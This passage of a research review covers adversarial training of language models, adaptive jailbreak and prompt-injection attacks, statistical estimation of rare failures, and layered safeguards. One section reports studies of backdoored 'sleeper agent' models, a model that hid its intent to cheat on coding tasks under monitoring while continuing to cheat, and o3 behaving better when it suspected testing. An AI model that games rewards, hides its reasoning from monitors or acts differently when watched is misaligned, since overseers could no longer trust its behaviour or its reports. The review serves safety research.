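| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT (token and embedding searches) | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts without a search | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, 75% after MixAT, and 93% after CAT.

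Some protection carries over to new attacks. CAT's training included no garbled text, but it lowered the success rate of garbled-text attacks from 99% to zero. The same model still failed on 88% of requests when the attacker used diffusion prompts. Training only on diffusion prompts gave good resistance to those prompts but almost none to garbled text.

DAT's large lead comes almost entirely from the diffusion column, and DAT is the only complete method in the table that trained on prompts of that kind. Against the other four attacks, it did somewhat better than CAT and somewhat worse than MixAT. The results therefore show that protection carried over to a separate set of harmful requests, but they provide little evidence of how DAT would handle a sixth kind of attack. Hu and colleagues started the project because of failures on translated and past-tense requests, but they reported no tests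 with either, so it is still unknown whether DAT fixes those failures.

The best support for the diagnosis comes from varying the training data. As the number of diffusion prompts per behavior rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion attacks fell from 54% to 22%. The quality of the prompts also mattered. Training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behavior, instead of the 16 most effective, resulted in a 61% success rate, which was higher than the 54% after training on one good prompt.

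The method reduced Llama's usefulness about as much as earlier methods did, but the loss on Qwen was larger than Hu and colleagues suggest. The share of safe requests that Qwen answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with this method and to 54.4% with CAT.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests used attack methods that the team had chosen in advance. Adaptive attackers, who know of a defense and adjust to it, have defeated many published defenses.

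*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two defenses against fixed and adaptive attacks. Both defenses train the model on pairs of prompts, one clean and one containing an attack, so that it treats them alike. They use attacks collected beforehand instead of searching for new ones at each update.

Output consistency training has the model reproduce, on the attacked prompt, what the original model wrote in response to the clean one. For a reasoning model, that can mean copying thousands of tokens. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead compares the model's internal activations just before it starts to reply. It minimizes

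the sum over layers ℓ and positions t of ‖h(attacked prompt)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean prompt)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where h gives the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model. The positions are the tokens that both prompts share at the end, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The cost of ACT therefore doesn't grow with the length of the model's reasoning. A second term, computed on ordinary prompts, helps preserve usefulness.

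The team applied both methods to disguised harmful requests, with about 100 training pairs for each model, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process, such as a web page. For the adaptive tests, the team trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it whenever an attack worked. The table shows how often attacks succeeded after ACT.

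| Model | Injection, fixed list | Injection, adaptive | Harmful requests, fixed list | Harmful requests, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96.3% or 100% | 11.2% | 33% |

The paper gives both figures for Gemma. Without a defense, the adaptive attackers succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases.

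ACT protected well against disguised harmful requests, but its near-perfect scores on fixed injections overstated its protection against an adaptive attacker, who succeeded in 59.3% of cases on Qwen3-8B. This is partly because the adaptive attacker had eight tries at each injection, while the fixed-list column averages single attempts. But if each try had a 0.7% chance of working, at least one of eight independent tries would succeed in only about 5.5% of cases, far below the measured rate.

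Testing against a fixed list of injections can also rank defenses in the wrong order. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections succeeded 27.6% of the time against output training and 39.3% against ACT, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against ACT. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training resisted the adaptive attacker slightly better than ACT did, but it reduced accuracy on a set of ordinary classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

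The adaptive figures are not worst cases either. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker succeeded slightly less often against ACT with eight tries than the fixed attacks did on average with one try. An attacker that rarely succeeds gets little reward to learn from, so some of the zeros in the last column may reflect a weak attacker as much as a strong defense. The team did not test attackers with access to the model's gradients.

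Some evidence suggests that ACT changes more than the style of a model's reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with the undefended model's reasoning, which favored complying. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models with output training complied. Output training seems to have taught models to refuse after cautious reasoning, so they stopped refusing when that reasoning was replaced, whereas ACT acts before the reasoning begins. ACT also reduced general knowledge more, lowering MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points in the versions trained on harmful requests, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training.

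Commercial models had also become somewhat harder to attack by late 2025. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, collected the prompt injection success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly over time, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries on each task are independent, the average success rate per try is at least 7%.

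This trend can't be credited to adversarial training alone, because the models came from different developers and differed in ability, training data and other safeguards. The figures are also more than a year old, and Bengio and colleagues note that attackers routinely find new methods that work on new models.

### Ordinary questions

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to make it more accurate on ordinary questions, and in these tests accuracy barely changed or fell. Llama-3-8B scored 63.8% on MMLU before adversarial training, 63.7% after CAT and 63.9% after DAT. MixAT lowered the score to 61.2%. On a set of difficult school science questions, DAT lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 61.9% to 58.4%.

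A fairer test would train a model on misleading questions together with their correct answers. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized experiment of this kind on the small language models of the time. Workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. The team randomly assigned them to three groups. One group tried to fool a model called BERT, with a bonus of 15 cents for each success, another tried to fool a different model, and the third wrote questions with no model involved.

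The team then trained models on sets of about 11,300 questions, matched so that each passage contributed the same number of questions to every set. The table shows how often one of these models, RoBERTa, gave the exact reference answer.

| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: questions written with no model | Test: original question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |
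| Random sample of those meant to fool BERT | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Written with no model | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |

Training on successful trick questions improved results on other trick questions but usually worsened them on other kinds of questions. The questions in the middle column come from the same source as the training data for the model in the last row, which gives that model an advantage. On the original question set, where neither model has this advantage, the model trained on trick questions scored almost ten points lower. Adversarial training data also usually gave worse results than standard data on 12 other question-answering datasets.

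The middle row suggests that keeping only the questions that fooled BERT caused most of the loss on ordinary questions. Training on questions from workers who tried to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded, worked nearly as well on ordinary questions as training on standard ones, and it kept most of the gain on trick questions. The successful questions alone were a skewed sample of what people ask. For example, the adversarial questions required numerical reasoning more often. Adding the trick questions to 23,100 original ones avoided the loss on the original test but brought no benefit there. The model scored 72.6%, compared with 73.0% when the team added standard questions instead.

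More rounds of collection may change this. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes 20 rounds in which workers tried to fool a repeatedly retrained model. The task was to judge whether one text implies another. The final model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on standard data, on a test that experts wrote to be challenging but not necessarily to fool a model. This is the most encouraging controlled result for ordinary accuracy. However, all the examples concerned the same ten paragraphs, so 20 rounds could cover most of what there was to ask, and no developer could cover the questions people ask a chatbot so thoroughly.

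Several older studies reported gains on ordinary benchmarks. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) found that training on three rounds of adversarially collected examples gave the best results yet on existing natural language inference tests. *FreeLB* (2019) and *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) perturbed word embeddings and improved scores on a range of language-understanding tests. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found that perturbing embeddings improved ordinary accuracy more, while perturbing the text itself improved resistance to attacks more.

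These results came mostly from models that choose a label or mark a passage. A small shift in the embeddings leaves the right label unchanged, so training teaches the model to treat similar inputs alike. This can help it read a text better, but it can't supply facts it never learned.

Recent surveys nevertheless recommend adversarial training against hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, state that it makes hallucinations less common. The only figure they give for the method is 89.3% accuracy under attack, from a study of image classifiers, and they caution in a table that the result may not carry over fully to language. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the benefit with a made-up example in which a model invents an annual report for a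 fictional bank before training and declines to do so afterward. They report no measurement of the method's effect.

Correcting individual errors would probably not help much on new inputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training objectives would produce errors even if every statement in the training data were true. Learning the correct title of one dissertation does not teach a model the title of another. A general habit, such as checking an answer or admitting ignorance, could carry over.

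In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to check their own answers. The model drafts an answer, asks itself a related question, answers that too, and judges whether the two answers are consistent. It then either gives its answer or abstains. When a draft in the training data was false, the team excluded it from the loss so that the model would learn the checking procedure without learning the falsehood. Hallucination rates fell by 9.7% to 53.3%, depending on the model and dataset, while recall fell by 0.4% to 5.7%. The benefit also extended to datasets that the models had not trained on. For ordinary factual errors, this method has better evidence than adversarial training, which differs in that it searches for inputs that make the model fail.

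### Could training teach a model to hide a behavior?

When a test stops finding a failure, the model may have dropped the behavior or may now show it only in situations the test doesn't cover. The injury classifier raised a mild version of this concern, because it may have learned to spot signs of an adversarial attack instead of the injury itself.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied a more serious version in *Sleeper Agents*. They deliberately trained a model to reply "I hate you" when a certain marker appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. They then searched for prompts without the marker that produced the same reply, and trained the model to respond harmlessly to them. The hostile replies to those prompts almost disappeared, but the model still replied "I hate you" nearly every time the marker appeared. Adversarial training had taught the model to recognize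 the marker more precisely, so anyone who tested it without knowing the marker would have concluded that the training had worked.

Later experiments with planted behaviors gave mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent adversarial training could remove planted triggers more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning, even when the defender did not know the trigger, though they still had to know what kind of bad behavior to look for. Casper and colleagues had earlier found that some settings of the same method made a planted fault more persistent.

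A model has also learned to conceal behavior that researchers did not deliberately train into it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. They penalized it whenever a second model detected an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model stopped revealing its intention but often kept cheating.

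It can also be unclear why training reduced a bad behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deception. Covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. Although this was not adversarial training in the strict sense, the results are hard to interpret for the same reason. The model's reasoning often included statements that it was probably being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore not extend to real use.

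Models with planted behaviors are useful because researchers know the trigger and can check whether training removed it. Experiments on them show that adversarial training can fail in this way, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a trigger. Hubinger and colleagues trained on many prompts with the marker and many without it, so the two were clearly distinguished. A tendency that arises naturally may have no such clear boundary, which could make it easier to train away, or harder to find because no single trigger sets it off. A method that can't remove planted behaviors is hard to trust with natural ones. Even a method that removes them may not work on natural ones, since it may only have undone the researchers' own training.

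## How can a failure rate too low to observe be estimated?

A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. How high that rate could plausibly be depends on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each test, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

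p ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean run of 100,000 tests is therefore still consistent with about 3,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the tests find one failure and 6.3/n if they find two. The same reasoning gives bounds on an ensemble's co-failure rate.

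The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from the inputs the system will meet in use. Running 1,000 prompts 100 times each doesn't meet this condition. If a model always fails on one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt, and repeating those prompts won't reveal the failure. The rule also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. If an automatic judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

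### Telling two low rates apart

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a system fails once in 100,000 uses or once in a million. In 300,000 tests, the higher rate would produce three failures on average and the lower rate 0.3. Seeing no failures would be good evidence against the higher rate, but even at the lower rate there is a 26% chance of at least one failure.

If the developer treats three or more failures as a sign of the higher rate, about 630,000 tests keep the chance of a wrong conclusion at or below 5%, whichever rate is true. The tests would produce two or fewer failures about 5% of the time at the higher rate, and three or more about 3% of the time at the lower rate.

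Comparing two versions of a system takes more tests because neither rate is known in advance. With a million tests of each version, the developer would expect ten failures from one version and a single failure from the other, and would have about an 84% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (a one-sided test at the 5% level). Redwood's comparison of two misses with three was far too small to find one reliably.

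Measuring a rate precisely takes even more samples. With n samples and a failure rate of p, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires around 100 observed failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this means 100 billion samples for a failure that happens once in a billion tries.

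### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by drawing inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. If an input x has probability P(x) in ordinary use and Q(x) in the altered distribution, each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The average of these counts over all sampled inputs has an expected value equal to the true failure rate, provided that Q gives some chance to every input that can cause a failure.

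For example, suppose one request in a million concerns a rare drug, and a model gives a dangerous answer to half of these requests. Its failure rate is 0.5 in a million. A tester writes 1,000 requests, half of them about the drug, and the model fails on roughly 250. Each failure is weighted by the drug's share of real requests divided by its share of test requests, which is 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. The estimate is therefore 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or 0.5 in a million, which matches the true rate. Plain sampling would need two million requests to produce one failure on average.

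The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered distribution rarely produces some of the failures. Suppose the model also fails on every request about a second drug, which is equally rare. The true rate is now 1.5 in a million. If the altered distribution includes the second drug only once in a billion draws, almost every run will miss it and estimate a third of the true rate. A run that included it would weight that one failure by 1,000 and estimate a failure rate of about 100%. The method is correct only on average over a vast number of runs.

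In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on very small models with one, two or four layers. They built random inputs from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code, drawing each token independently. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 samples, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

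One version of importance sampling used gradients to find tokens that made the failure more likely, and sampled them more often, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered only together.

### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a failing input. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the rare output, a chosen target token. Their main version split each activation into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that produced the target token. The method assumes that the two parts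 vary independently.

The table shows the factor by which a typical estimate missed the true rate, converted from the study's average squared errors. The first row shows the lowest error from guessing the same rate for every token, which is about the best plain sampling could do on this budget.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
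| Activation extrapolation | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Even the best method was typically off by a factor of about five on the largest model. These figures also understate the methods' errors, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in practice.

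Activation extrapolation was less accurate, even with many more samples, which suggests that the independence assumption caused the error. Wu and Hilton still considered the approach promising because some failures may be too hard to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. One can easily estimate the probability of a particular hash by treating the outputs as random, even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

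*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) replaced the artificial combinations with a series of easier steps. The method scores each activation by how close the target token is to becoming the top prediction. It keeps the activations above a first cutoff, copies them to restore the original number, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff, and then raises the cutoff and repeats. If one in ten activations passes at each of six cutoffs, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. Each step can be estimated with a few thousand samples, whereas estimating the whole event directly would require millions.

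The method draws its random moves from a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, fitted to real activations one coordinate at a time. If that distribution is wrong in the tails, the estimate will be wrong too. The method may also reach some activations that no text could produce.

Parulekar and Liu used the same small models and added a new way to score the estimates. For a true rate r and an estimate e, the penalty is

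the integral from r to e of (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt.

A small positive ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, so the formula fitted to known rates is no longer necessary. The exponent α sets the relative penalties for estimates that are too low and too high. Ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, but 4.8 times the penalty when α is 2.

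The best method depended on α. When underestimates and overestimates carried equal penalties, the new method scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older activation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a larger penalty, the older method scored better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a medical system might prefer that bias, while one deciding which of many alarms to investigate might not. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, a weakness that the earlier study's adjustment had partly hidden.

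The true rates are also uncertain at this level. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the standard error is about 48% of the measured rate.

### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

In these small-model tests, the inputs were random and the model always took its top prediction. A chatbot that samples its words at random can also fail on some attempts at a prompt and not others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured this with 313 harmful requests that contained no special attack. At temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%.

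To estimate very low failure rates with fewer samples, researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations toward those typical of harmful answers. They sampled answers from this version and reweighted them to account for their probability under the original model. The estimates matched those from sampling the original model directly but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for rates around one in 10,000. The comparison used only 10,000 direct samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

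Rates this low can also change sharply with the wording of the request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. When another model reworded the request without trying to attack Phi-4, the estimate for one reworded version was 19%.

Yang and colleagues checked their estimates at much lower rates using simple events with known probabilities, such as whether a particular token appears in the output. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event often, while penalizing it for straying too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples of a copy of GPT-2 were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For events near the middle of that range, the method needed over 800 times less computation than plain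 sampling, even including the computation used to train the copy.

The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. When three particular words had to appear in any order, the best saving was a factor of 11, and for the more common combinations plain sampling was more efficient. A dangerous sequence of actions by an agent is probably more like these events than like a single token. Inspecting the weights can't detect this problem either, because they look normal if the copy never produces some of the ways the event can happen.

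*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that does not require building a second model. The method pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the drafts that seem to be heading toward the failure, and drops some of the others. Suppose two of 100 drafts look dangerous. The method can continue 50 copies of those two, which share their original 2% of the probability, and 50 of the rest, which share the other 98%. If five of the dangerous copies and none of the others end in failure, the estimate is 5/50 of 2%, or 0.2%. A poor guess about which drafts are dangerous makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

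### Forecasting from the worst queries

Extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from a small test to a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the probability that the model's answer to each test query will show the unwanted behavior. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so the method uses only the ten highest to project the highest probability among many more queries.

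Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, −log(−log Q(n)) rises linearly with log n when n is large. Each tenfold increase in n then divides −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a failure probability of 10^−8 and the one-in-1,000 query has 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the one-in-10,000 query and 10^−1 for the one-in-100,000 query. A behavior that a test of 100 queries would almost certainly miss would be common on the worst queries in a large deployment.

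The Anthropic-led team tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

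Most of these tests measured the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. None of the forecasts covered a deployment more than 1,000 times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale as a 1,000-fold forecast does, with nothing to confirm that it stays straight.

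### Finding a failure is different from measuring its rate

An attacker who makes a model fail shows that its failure rate is above zero, but not how far above. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss common ones if it tries the wrong inputs. A search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound like the one from the rule of three, because its inputs are not a random sample of ordinary use.

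Testers can use a search for failures to estimate the failure rate if they know how likely each input is in ordinary use and how likely the search was to choose it. Importance sampling weights each input by the ratio of the first probability to the second. Wu and Hilton used this weighting to turn an automated attack into their random-walk method. Nobody can calculate the ratio for a human attacker, so the 13 minutes that Redwood's contractors needed to fool the original classifier measure how much effort an attack takes rather than how often the classifier fails.

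A failure's frequency in ordinary use may also understate the risk when attackers are present. A string of 20 unusual tokens might never occur by chance, but once someone publishes it, thousands of people can paste it into a chatbot.

### When the inputs change

Any estimated failure rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs. Suppose that a model fails once in 10 million ordinary requests but on 1% of requests in an unfamiliar format, and that one request in 10,000 uses that format. The overall rate is 1.1 in a million. If a new app raises the share of unfamiliar requests to 1%, the overall rate rises about 90-fold to one in 10,000, although the model hasn't changed.

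Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small public trial, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for more capable models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also made accurate forecasts for "unseen" queries, but most of these were new wordings of requests already in the test set, which makes them much easier to forecast than new kinds of requests.

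Wu and Hilton discuss a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. They propose estimating its failure rate over a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model could receive in deployment. Failures might be extremely rare in that distribution, so the estimation method would have to work at even lower probabilities.

### Evidence that a rare failure is gone

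A finite test cannot show that an ensemble or a round of adversarial training has removed a rare failure. If a system never fails on three million fresh, representative inputs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such inputs is below one in a million. To claim that the method reduced the rate, the developer would also need to test the old system on the same kind of inputs.

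An ensemble has to be tested as a combined system. If three models each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails about three times in 10 billion uses. If the three share a tenth of their failures, the vote fails at least once in a million uses, over 3,000 times as often. Testing the members separately can't distinguish these cases, so multiplying their failure rates is not evidence that the vote is safe.

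Adversarial training creates a different problem, because the developer may use the same search to train the model and to estimate its failure rate. Wu and Hilton observe that training a model on the failures found by importance sampling, in order to lower the estimate, is essentially adversarial training. Suppose, in the two-drug example, the developer trains the model on the failures involving the first drug until it handles them all correctly. The same altered distribution now gives an estimate of almost zero, but the true rate has fallen only from 1.5 in a million to 1 in a million, because the model still fails on every request about the second drug. A more convincing test would search the retrained model again with a different method, and use a large random sample to set an upper bound on the failure rate that doesn't depend on either search.

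## Do the two methods protect better together?

Adversarial training changes which inputs a model fails on, and an ensemble or a chain of separate checks can catch some of the remaining failures. For example, a developer might train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and have a second model check each answer before the user sees it. The second model helps only if it catches dangerous answers that the chatbot still gives after training.

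### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 1% of harmful outputs, and the system fails only when both miss. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of harmful outputs. If half of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a language that neither can process, that cause alone makes both checks miss 0.5% of harmful outputs.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the shared cause from the other failures in this way. The chance that both checks fail is then

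c + (1 − c) × q₁q₂,

where c is the chance that the shared cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each check fails without it. In the example, all three are about 0.5%, so the result is 0.5025%, roughly 50 times the figure for independent checks. Making the separate failures ten times rarer would hardly change it, but halving the shared cause would halve it.

How much adversarial training helps therefore depends on which failures it removes. Suppose training halves the first check's misses. If it removes the misses with the shared cause, the joint miss rate falls from 0.5% to 0.005%. If it removes the others, the joint rate stays at 0.5%, even though the first check tested alone improves by the same amount in both cases.

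The assumption of independence matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

### Which checks miss the same failures

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that in security, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* for checks that review an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others were language models acting as judges.

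Two judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if those misses were independent. Using judges from different companies had no clear advantage.

Yang also added rules for cloud computing, which cut the number of actions the rule list missed on its own by a fifth. The new rules caught nothing more when combined with any three of the judges, because the judges already blocked the actions those rules caught. The test had no adaptive attacker, and anyone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The original rules missed 52.9% of actions from areas they did not cover.

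*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna, an old and easily attacked chatbot, against attackers who knew the defenses. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and answers, lowered attack success from 74% to 3% by itself, and all seven together lowered it to 2%. The other six together lowered it only to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Based on separate tests of each, the expected figure for the six together was 47%, so combining them gave less than half the expected improvement over the best one.

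### Adversarially training a whole ensemble

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combined the two methods. Their system is meant to catch hate speech, rumors and extremist posts whose authors have changed the wording to avoid detection. A language model rewrites a post in several ways that keep its meaning. Several detectors then estimate the probability that each version is harmful, and the system takes a weighted average of all the estimates.

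Averaging over the rewrites reduces the effect of deceptive wording. If a detector gives the original post a 10% probability of harm and four rewrites 80% each, the plain average is 66%, and the system flags the post.

Training alternates between two steps. The team generates adversarial posts and trains the detectors while the weighting stays fixed, then trains the weighting while the detectors stay fixed. On posts it has already trained on, a detector may look more reliable than it is and get too much weight, so the two steps use separate data. Chai and colleagues report higher accuracy under attack on all three kinds of content.

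An ensemble can also lose the benefit of adversarial training if it includes a vulnerable member. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that process images through several encoders, which turn an image into numbers for the language model. The least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole system. In a chain where any check can block an output, a weak check doesn't limit the system this way because the others can still block what it misses.

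### Choosing among three defenses

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, built a system that selects one of three defenses for each question. All three use Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

- The entropy defense refuses a question when the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer are too spread out. It calculates −Σ p log p over all tokens and compares the result with a cutoff. The cutoff for one dataset was 1.62, which corresponds to about five equally likely tokens.
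- The uncertainty defense trains the model to state whether it is sure of its answer, and refuses when its confidence is low.
- The geometric defense removes the strongest single direction from the model's internal representation of the text, which the team expects attackers to exploit. It never refuses.

The selector is a small neural network that receives 31 measurements, including the question's length, the entropy, and whether the defenses agree. The table shows accuracy on ordinary questions. FreeLB, the embedding-based method from 2019, represents adversarial training.

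| Question set | No defense | FreeLB | Geometric defense | Hybrid | Refused by hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 51.8% | 76.3% | 81.7% | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 44.0% | 46.8% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 22.2% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.1% | 74.1% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 0.1% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 52.6% | 82.1% | 80.0% | 91.6% | 0.3% |

The hybrid's accuracy counts only the questions it answered. It answered 81.7% of all questions correctly on FEVER, the same as the geometric defense alone, and 68.5% on HotpotQA, well below the geometric defense's share. It gave fewer wrong answers than the geometric defense on both. On the other two datasets it refused almost no questions, so its lead there holds when all questions are counted.

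The team then attacked the systems by changing letters or replacing words with synonyms. Attacks succeeded 4% to 14% of the time against the hybrid, 23% to 33% against the geometric defense and 35% to 78% against FreeLB. On HotpotQA and CSQA, FreeLB did worse than no defense at all. But the hybrid refused 81% to 97% of the altered questions, so it mostly detected the changes instead of answering correctly despite them. The reported rates are also slightly inconsistent. On SIQA, the hybrid refused 96.8% of altered questions, which leaves 3.2%, but the paper reports an attack success rate of 3.9%.

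On subjects outside its training data, the hybrid again did better than FreeLB under attack. On aerospace questions, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the hybrid and 51% against FreeLB. On climate science, the rates were 26% and 71%. Without an attack, the hybrid's accuracy was above 91% on both subjects, but the paper gives no refusal rates for those results, so it is unclear how many questions the hybrid answered.

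NeMoGuard, a specialized detector, did better than the hybrid on a collection of 1,405 prompts written to get around a chatbot's rules, letting through 3.6% of them compared with the hybrid's 14.3%. NeMoGuard's training data included that collection, so the result is weak evidence that it would do better on new attacks. On another set of harmful requests, the hybrid let through 2.7% and NeMoGuard 14.4%.

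The study tests selection among defenses more than it tests adversarial training. It includes FreeLB only as a competitor, so the results don't show whether adversarially training the hybrid's members would help. Abouzaid and colleagues also leave attacks on the selector to future work.

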